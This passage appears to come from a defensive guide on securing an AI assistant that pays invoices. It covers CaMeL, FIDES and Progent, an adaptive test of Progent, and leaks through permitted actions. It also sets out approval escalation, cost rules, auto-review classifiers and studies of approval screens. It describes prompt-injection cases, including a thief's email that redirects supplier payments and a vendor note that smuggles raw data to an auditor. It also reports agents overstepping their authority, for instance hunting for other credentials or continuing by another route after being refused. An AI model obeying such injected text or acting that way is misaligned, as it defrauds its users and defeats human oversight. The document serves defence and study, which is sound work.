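The task figures for FIDES measure something different from the others. They come from tests with policy enforcement, which badly hampers a basic planner, so they don't show how many fewer tasks FIDES completes than an undefended agent. With enforcement off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, a drop due to the extra machinery alone.

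CaMeL's 77% depends on a strong model. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed only about a quarter of ordinary tasks in the AutoDojo tests, probably because a weaker model writes worse programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% but cites a different paper for it, so the Narisetty figure is safer. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

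Most of these results come from fixed attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same kind of evidence once made detectors look reliable. There is a decent reason to expect fixed rules to hold up better. An attacker has to make the text look harmless to beat a detector, but has to reach the goal through actions the rule allows to beat a fixed rule, and that may not be possible.

### The adaptive test of Progent

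In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent by attacking its weakest part, the language model that updates the rules. They wrote an injection that presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already authorised step in the task, hoping the model would widen the agent's permissions to include it. The agent and the rule-updating model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The team took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each user task with every injection task, and ran the test three times.

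| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

(The completion rates come from runs under the standard attack.)

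On average, the adapted attack did worse than the standard one. The team thinks this is probably because the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which hurt the attack more than any widening of the rules helped it. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

In banking, the setting closest to an accounts department, the adapted attack succeeded twice as often. The team dismisses the rise as within one standard deviation, although 1.8 percentage points is slightly more than either standard deviation it reports. But with 72 pairs and three runs, the two rates represent only about 4 and 8 successes in 216 attempts each.

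The test was mild because, unlike the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study, nobody revised the injection after each failure. The workspace results cannot show whether Progent works, because the small model ignored those injections even with no defence. The team left out the travel tasks, on which the model got stuck in long loops. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, and they call their results preliminary and not peer-reviewed. The test adds a little to the case that fixed rules are harder to get round than detectors, but it is far from settling the matter.

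Progent did not change how many banking tasks the agent completed, but it roughly halved the number of Slack and workspace tasks completed. The protected runs also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

### Wrong values in permitted actions

A permitted action can still do harm through its contents. When an assistant answers an outsider's email, a hidden injection can make the model encode confidential information in invisible characters, even though the reply goes to the intended recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that neither a fixed plan nor a quarantined model prevents this. The attack can work whenever the quarantined model has access to the confidential information and also writes the reply. FIDES's confidentiality labels can block such a reply if someone has labelled the information correctly.

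These systems also do little about attacks that make the agent tell the user something false. Such attacks got past MELON too, and CaMeL's stated aims explicitly exclude them.

Data can also leak without appearing in any tool call. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, so the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. An error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value reveals whether the secret has that value. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

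### Somebody has to write the policies

The protection depends on the quality of the rules and labels behind it. CaMeL's developers say that users must write the policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully understood the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. CaMeL has a separate policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect an organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest building policies from shared modules in a purpose-built language, which should help, though people would still have to decide which rules the modules contain.

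Labels can be wrong from the start. All these systems treat the user's input as trusted, including any outside text pasted into it. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES also treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

Data can also lose its label when it is copied. If an older tool once copied an account number from an email into the supplier file, line 3 of the first program would treat it as the company's own data, and the policy would allow the payment. To prevent that, the company has to store the number's origin with the number in the file, or stop every program from writing unverified numbers there.

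### Work that depends on what the agent reads

The largest losses fall on tasks in which the agent has to read something to know what to do next. Costa and colleagues define these precisely. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's tools and files contain the data *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible *d*:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

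Forwarding a supplier's latest email to a manager is data-independent if a variable can stand in for the email's text. Completing everything on today's to-do list is data-dependent, because the agent has to know what is on the list to choose its actions. An agent that can neither read the contents of its variables nor query a quarantined model about them can do only data-independent tasks.

Restricting a quarantined model's answers makes some of the remaining tasks possible. If the user asks the agent to add meeting requests to a calendar, the quarantined model can classify an email as a meeting request or not and extract the date. An attacker can get a false meeting into the calendar but can't make the agent do anything else. This works when the user or developer can foresee the branches the task could take. It doesn't help with an open-ended to-do list. Narisetty and colleagues say the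 deepest open problem in the field is which of these open-ended tasks can be secured.

How much this matters depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness, since strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. They expect an agent that answers questions from a database to lose more, because it could no longer use the results of one query to decide whether to run another.

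Most of an accounts department's invoices are routine, and a program like the one for Marlow Paper can pay them in a loop. But one supplier may email to offer a credit for part of an order that arrived damaged, and another may ask the company to split a payment because of a dispute. The program has no code to handle either request, so the assistant has to leave those invoices unpaid until the clerk reads the emails.

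## Deciding which actions need a person

The clerk receives the invoices that the assistant can't process safely, along with any payment that a CaMeL policy holds for approval. The company gains little from the assistant if the clerk has to approve everything it does, but if the clerk approves nothing, the thief only has to get past software. The company therefore needs a rule for which actions require a person's approval, and a way to hold those actions until that person decides.

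### The escalation path

Escalation means passing a proposed action to someone with authority and holding it until that person decides. Suppose the thief's email leads the assistant to propose new bank details for Marlow Paper. The proposal then goes through six steps:

1. **Hold.** A program between the model and the record software stores the tool call. The model can't edit the stored call or reach the record software any other way.
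2. **Sort.** The program's rules class the call as forbidden, allowed or referred to a person.
3. **Send.** If the rules refer the call, the program sends an approval request to someone with authority over that kind of action. The clerk may approve payments, for example, while only the finance manager may approve new bank details.
4. **Decide.** The manager answers in a signed-in session that the model can't write to. An approval quoted in an email doesn't count, because attackers can forge one.
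5. **Execute.** The program runs the stored call or tells the model that the manager refused it.
6. **Log.** The program records the call, the source of its arguments, who decided, and when.

If nobody answers before a deadline, the program refuses the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar default for its coding agent. After repeated blocked actions, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface.

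The agent must not be able to edit the rules, and the order in which they are applied matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an Approval Gate, in which the program applies the bans first, then the permissions, and sends everything else to a person. A broad permission therefore can't override a ban, and an action that nobody foresaw doesn't go through automatically.

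### What to sort by

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Further criteria may follow from the mistakes Anthropic has logged from its own agents. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent tried to delete them from the shared server, which is hard to undo, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

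Who bears the harm also matters. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Users can accept risks to their own work, but not to other people's. The agent had guessed the job's identifier, so the case also shows why it matters where a value came from. For a payment, an account number from the supplier file deserves more trust than one from an email.

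Finally, an action can depart from what the user asked for. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent chooses to do on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it.

An accounts department might sort its assistant's actions like this:

| Proposed action | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Changes nothing | Allow |
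| Pay a $400 invoice that matches a purchase order, to the account on file | Small, requested and checked against records | Allow |
| Pay an $18,000 invoice to the account on file | Large and hard to recover | Refer |
| Save bank details from an email | Diverts later payments, and the number came from outside | Refer |
| Agree to a supplier's new contract terms | The clerk asked only for payments | Refer |
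| Email the supplier file to an outside address | Irreversible, and affects every supplier | Forbid |
| Edit these rules | Removes the protection | Forbid |

### When a review is worth its cost

The limit between a small payment and a large one doesn't have to be a guess. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *r* the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Let *h* be the cost of a review, *f* the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action, and *B* the value of a good action. Referring an action is better than allowing it when

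*p* × *r* × *L* > *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the average value lost to mistaken refusals.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of those, a review costs $2, the reviewer refuses a tenth of good payments, and a good payment is worth $20 to the company. If a harmful payment loses $50,000, a review saves $25 on average and costs about $4, so it is justified. If the loss is $500, the review saves only 25 cents. Review breaks even at a loss of about $8,000.

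The rule compares referring an action with allowing it, but the company can also forbid it. The average net value per proposed payment is:

| Decision | Possible loss of $50,000 | Possible loss of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | −$30.02 | $19.48 |
| Refer | −$9.02 | $15.73 |
| Forbid | $0 | $0 |

For the larger loss, referring the payment to a reviewer is much better than allowing it, but forbidding it is better still, because the reviewer misses half of the harmful payments. With these figures, the company should allow payments when the possible loss is below about $8,000, refer them when it is between about $8,000 and $32,000, and forbid them above that.

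A better check, such as the phone call in the earlier example, would change the answer. That call caught 95% of forged changes and blocked 2% of genuine ones. If it costs $10 of somebody's time, a payment with a possible loss of $50,000 is worth about $7 on average, so the company can make the payment.

A less reliable reviewer may not be worth having. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, referring an action to a person is never the best of the three choices, whatever the size of the loss.

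*p* is the hardest figure to estimate, and it varies greatly between kinds of action. If 1 in 20 emailed requests to change bank details is fraudulent, referring such a request to a person is better than allowing it once the possible loss exceeds about $156. This is a good reason to sort actions by where the request came from as well as by amount.

OpenAI uses a similar calculation to decide which problems an automated code reviewer should report. ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex* gives it as the chance that a finding is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the burden of having a person check it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the burden of a false alarm. The reasoning is that people bypass a safeguard that interrupts them too often, however good it is technically.

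### What deployed agents ask about

Most deployed agents ask the user for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 deployed agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 15 ask for approval during a task, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accept written rules. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, which is roughly what CaMeL and FIDES depend on.

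Most of the 15 systems request approval for one command or tool call at a time, so reorganising a program's login code with Claude Code can produce dozens of requests. The coding agent Devin instead requests approval for a plan and later for the finished changes. Some systems request approval only when the agent tries to leave a sandbox, when a command matches a dangerous pattern, or when the agent's confidence falls below a set level.

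Many systems also offer an "always allow" button, which saves time but permanently widens what the agent can do. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that allowed those permissions to be narrowed again. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a request for approval. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost anything.

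Wang and colleagues conclude that people are indispensable because only the user knows what the user wants. That is true, but a user who knows what they want may still lack the facts, as the clerk does about Marlow Paper's bank. They also claim that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That claim was already doubtful in April 2026, when OpenAI released a mode in which a second model makes many of those decisions.

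### Sandboxes that remove the need to ask

A developer can reduce the number of approval requests by making most actions harmless. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands can read and write files in the current folder without approval, but can't modify files elsewhere. They can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address. If a command needs something outside these limits, Claude Code asks the user.

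The sandbox has to limit both network and file access. A command with unrestricted network access could send private files to an attacker, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox. Even with both limits, Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read and damage a project folder it can change. Claude Code's built-in file tools also run outside this sandbox.

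A programmer can let an agent experiment on a copy of a project in a sandbox and then throw the copy away. A payment takes effect only outside the sandbox, so a person or an automated check still has to decide whether to allow it.

### Letting another model approve

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary. The mode changes only who reviews these actions, not the sandbox itself. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often in this mode than with manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

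Claude Code's auto mode works in a similar way. It allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder without further checks. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is a language model with instructions about what to block. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, it reasons in writing before making a final decision. Claude Code reports any block to the agent, which can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

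The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Instructions in a thief's email therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a deceived agent can't use its explanations to justify a harmful call. But Anthropic admits that the classifier also loses information about where the details in a call came from. If a call names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search result or made it up.

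Auto mode's published error rates vary widely:

| Test | Actions | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Real cases of agents exceeding their authority | 52 | 17% | – | Anthropic |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | – | Anthropic |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | – | Anthropic |
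| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% | BestHub |

The 17% is the most relevant of Anthropic's figures because it comes from real mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

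BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test with the highest miss rate, 81.0%. The test used 128 scenarios about jobs such as deleting branches and restarting services, and deliberately put targets the user had authorised next to unauthorised ones. The miss rate is therefore not an estimate of everyday performance. The figures also imply that auto mode let 51 of the 115 missed actions through before they reached the classifier, so improving the classifier would not catch them.

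Anthropic commissioned tests of 72 prompt injection attack scenarios, each run ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The comparison is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. These attacks didn't adapt to the reviewer, though, and OpenAI has since updated it.

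Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. It also added bans that the classifier can't override, mainly on sending code or secrets outside. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The cost rule supports that advice. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. About one in 5,900 of the actions it passes is then harmful. Using the earlier figures for the human reviewer, referring these actions to a person is better than allowing them only when the possible loss exceeds about $47,000, compared with $8,000 without a classifier. This assumes that the person catches half of the harmful actions the classifier missed, which may be optimistic. Nobody has shown, either, that a classifier tested on coding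 would do as well on payments.

### Commands to physical equipment

A wrong command to a pump or a valve can injure people. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on using AI with the systems that control such equipment, known as operational technology. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), lists prompt injection among the risks and states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

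CISA and its partners prefer to keep language models away from a plant's controls entirely. They recommend that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving the system a persistent connection back in. A system that predicts when a generator will fail can then only recommend maintenance. Engineers put the recommendation through their usual process for approving changes, so the command comes from someone who already had the authority to issue it.

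For AI systems that control equipment directly, the guidance recommends limiting what the system can do without a person and requiring an operator to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. It warns that trouble can escalate before operators notice. It also recommends logging the AI system under a separate identity from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which one issued a command.

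For the most dangerous commands, an organisation can require approval from two people. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces this rule from a US government catalogue of security controls. The rule is meant to reduce insider risk, and the catalogue suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people can't easily collude.

A second reviewer can also catch mistakes. In the example with a possible loss of $50,000, a second reviewer who also catches half of the harmful actions would save another $12.50 on average and cost about $3.60. But this assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both read the same misleading summary, the second may catch very little that the first missed.

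Two-person approval is also too slow for some urgent commands. An older version of the rule, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, didn't require two approvals when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. The current version tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals in such cases, which leaves the decision to each organisation.

The rule that no answer means no action can also fail in emergencies. Refusing a payment when nobody answers is a safe default because a late payment does little harm, but if the pressure in a tank is rising, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice. In the cost rule, *h* includes the harm done while a command waits, which can easily exceed any harm the review might prevent.

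Engineers can plan for emergencies without letting the language model act alone. They can decide in advance what state the equipment should go to, such as a closed valve or a stopped pump, and have conventional control software put it there when a sensor crosses a limit. People approve the rule beforehand, so no one has to approve the command at that moment. CISA and its partners similarly call for failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. They also want staff to keep practising manual operation so they don't lose the skills they need to take over from the AI.

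### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

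Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

The duty was to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in water and electricity supply. An amending law took effect in July 2026 and postponed it, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery and medical devices. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list, so the accounts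 department will probably have to decide for itself which payments need a person's approval.

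## What the approver sees and what approval covers

Once the accounts department has decided which actions to refer for approval, an approval protects the company only if the request is true and complete and the approver understands it. Many requests don't include enough information for anyone to judge them, and people who receive a lot of requests stop reading them carefully.

### Approval fatigue

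Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about requests from coding agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

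Researchers call this loss of care "approval fatigue". One interviewee said that after enough similar requests they "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. A third said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver some work.

People try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. But they can do this only if the request makes clear what kind of action needs approval.

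Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent proposes is probably fine, and a careful reader would approve most of it too, so this rate doesn't prove fatigue. It is much more worrying that Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Still, a high approval rate is a poor guide to what people want. A system that learned from past approvals which actions to allow automatically would be learning partly from approvals people gave because they were tired.

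In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent approval requests and an automatic reviewer that offers little transparency or control. ChatGPT's chat mode requested approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

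### Prompts that hide the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The paper concludes that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do, and six reports involved both. People who face hundreds of unclear prompts in a session have a good reason to switch on automatic approval.

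These counts don't show how often approval fails. People post about disasters, and hardly anyone reports the time a prompt stopped one.

In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. To judge the request, the user had to work out what the code would do. One of the approval options would also have let Codex use the same editing command later without asking.

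Short commands can be even less informative. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Although the prompt is accurate, the user can't make an informed decision from it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files changed and decides whether to keep the changes. YoloFS interrupts the user mainly for sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and YoloFS held the changes from the other 3 for the user's review.

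An accounts department could also hold changes to its supplier file and show the old and new entries side by side. It can't do this with a payment, which somebody has to judge before the money leaves.

### Fewer requests, but more bad approvals

Fewer requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions, which suggests that fatigue is not the whole problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking for permission on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as replying to invitations and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

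The participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40.3%. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because the whole study took about 11 minutes. Some of the approvals may reflect reasonable disagreement about what counts as overreach, since 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the approval rate falls to about 32%.

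Other participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They then received 10.9 approval requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions.

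It isn't clear why. Perhaps people who had just written a rule felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, so the groups weren't fully randomised. Even so, the result gives companies reason to doubt that writing "ask" beside every risky action is enough.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden sequence

A request can also be true and easy to read but leave out a fact the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent reconciling invoices for a user who has said that the external auditor may receive only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, without mentioning that it contains the raw rows.

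This request would produce a result the user has forbidden, because the file contains the raw rows. The request still looks normal, since the agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request with earlier events. A request to send money to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, because the reviewer can see the problem in the request itself.

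A complete log of the agent's work would contain the evidence, but the reviewer would have to find the relevant steps and connect them. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that does this for the reviewer. Software outside the agent records every tool call and tracks which data went into which file, much as CaMeL tracks values. The screen quotes the user's original restriction, then lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the decision buttons, it shows the combined effect, which is that the agent would send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

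### Four approval screens

To test this design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and divided them equally among four screens:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the same, plus the precise arguments of the tool call.
- **Full log:** the exact action, plus the user's original instructions and all earlier events in time order.
- **Summary of consequences:** the same facts as the full log, arranged around the combined effect.

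Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing, which makes 960 in total. Half of the requests were malicious.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
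| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Summary of consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement of 30.8 percentage points came from giving them more information, with the full log alone accounting for 22.5 points.

People were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones when they saw the summary. The gap between the two approval rates grew from 37 percentage points with the conventional prompt to 62 with the summary. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, but by much less than approvals of unsafe ones, so the summary did more than make people suspicious of every request.

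The evidence that the summary works better than the log is weaker. After adjusting for task, length and order, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may have made no difference. People decided about five seconds faster with it. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. A single sentence may not be enough to explain how data passed through three files.

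Results would probably be worse at work. The volunteers were unpaid, were recruited through social media and had nothing at stake. Half of the requests were malicious, so they also got plenty of practice at refusing. A clerk who sees one malicious request in a thousand gets much less practice, and may have already approved 50 requests that morning. Hossain and colleagues also call their analysis exploratory, and didn't register it in advance.

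The volunteers also saw only correct summaries. In a separate test, the tracking software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported too little evidence to judge the other 6. When the software misses a connection, the reviewer gets a confidently worded summary that omits the crucial fact, and may trust it more than a raw log. The study did not test whether reviewers would notice the omission.

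The same software can block actions without asking anyone. This cut the number of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 of 120 to 6 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. It also stopped each agent from completing four of 120 legitimate tasks. These were small models facing scripted attacks, but the results suggest that software should block an action when it can already tell that the action breaks the user's restriction, and that people are more useful when the software lacks the evidence to decide.

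### What a better screen is worth

The experiment also provides the catch and refusal rates used in the cost rule. As before, one payment in 1,000 is harmful, a review costs $2, and a good payment is worth $20. The company should allow the payment without review below the range in the fourth column and forbid it above that range.

| Screen | Harmful requests caught | Good requests refused | Refer when the possible loss is | Average net value if the possible loss is $50,000 |
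|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | $8,100 to $29,700 | −$11 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | $7,100 to $36,900 | −$6 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | $6,700 to $47,600 | −$1 |
| Summary of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | $6,400 to $62,700 | $3 |

A better screen changes the lower limit very little, so it isn't a reason to send people many more small payments, but it raises the upper limit a lot. When the possible loss is $50,000, forbidding the payment is better than referring it if the reviewer sees any of the first three screens. Referral is worthwhile only with the summary. The summary takes about 17 seconds longer to read than the conventional prompt, which costs 28 cents at $60 an hour for the reviewer's time.

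The exact limits are not very reliable because of the uncertainty about the summary and the unusual mix of requests. Yan's participants who decided on everything caught 59.7% of unrequested actions and refused about 5.9% of the required ones. Using those rates as a second estimate, referral would be worthwhile for losses between about $5,300 and $41,700. A department could get better figures by adding harmless test requests to its own queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

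### What a yes should cover

Even well-informed approval is useful only if the software then does what the person approved. Banks face this problem with online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which a customer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. This generates a code that authorises the payment. Under Article 5, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so a change to either makes it invalid. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

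An accounts department can apply much the same rules to its assistant's requests.

**Trusted software should write the approval request.** If the assistant believes the thief's email, its explanation will repeat the thief's story. The software should therefore copy the action from the stored tool call and the other facts from the company's records. If the approver needs to see the email, the screen should show it as a quotation from an outsider. The EU rule similarly requires banks to protect displayed information from tampering.

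The approval should cover the exact arguments of the tool call. When the approver says yes, the software can compute a fingerprint of the call, a short code that changes if anything in the call changes. It computes the fingerprint again just before execution and requires a new approval if the two differ. For a payment, the fingerprint should include the account number as well as the supplier's name, because somebody may edit the supplier's record between approval and execution. If the action sends a file, the fingerprint should also cover the file's contents.

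**Each approval should work only once.** Otherwise, the model could reuse approval for an $18,000 invoice to pay it again next week. Separate invoices for the same amount need separate approvals, which is one reason to include the invoice number in the fingerprint.

Approvals should expire, because a manager might approve a payment on Monday and learn on Wednesday that someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The EU rule's five-minute limit applies to how long a logged-in customer can be idle, not to the payment code, so the department has to choose its own limit. A few hours would be enough for most payments.

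**The software should limit approval requests.** Under the EU rule, a bank must block access after at most five failed attempts in a row. A similar limit would keep an agent from repeating a refused request until the approver gives in. The department should also limit the total number of requests. People took 33 seconds per request when shown the summary of consequences, so 100 requests would take 55 minutes. Requests above the limit should wait, because approving them automatically would reward an agent for asking too often.

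A refusal needs a clear scope as well. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route was consistent with the refusals. If a manager refuses to pay a certain account, the refusal should apply to every tool that can send money there.

The department can also approve payments in batches to save time. For a batch, the EU rule ties the code to the total amount and the list of payees. A company can be stricter and tie the approval to each payee's amount, so that nobody can move money between payees after approval.

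Attackers may also try to deceive the approval step itself, so the company should protect it as carefully as the payment software.

The EU's payment code won't necessarily protect the department's own transfers. Article 17 lets banks skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that the systems are at least as secure. Even where the code applies, it only ensures that the money goes to the payee the customer agreed to. If a thief has convinced the clerk that his account belongs to Marlow Paper, the code will still be valid.

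Article 13 requires strong authentication when a customer adds someone to a list of trusted payees, and lets the bank skip it for later payments to anyone on the list. An accounts department can follow this model for its supplier file by applying its strictest check to changes of bank details, which are rare, and asking for approval less often when paying accounts that have passed that check.

### The request to change Marlow Paper's account

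Suppose the thief's email leads the assistant to propose a new account for Marlow Paper. The finance manager's screen might contain this:

| What the screen shows | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| The clerk asked the assistant to pay this week's invoices | The clerk's own message |
| The assistant proposes to replace Marlow Paper's bank account | The stored tool call |
| The old and new account numbers, in full | The supplier file and the stored call |
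| The new number came from an outside email, and nobody has confirmed it | The record of the number's origin |
| If approved, $18,000 due on Friday and all later payments will go to the new account | The payment schedule |
| The result of the bank's name check | The bank |
| The supplier's phone number, and the date somebody last changed it | The supplier file |

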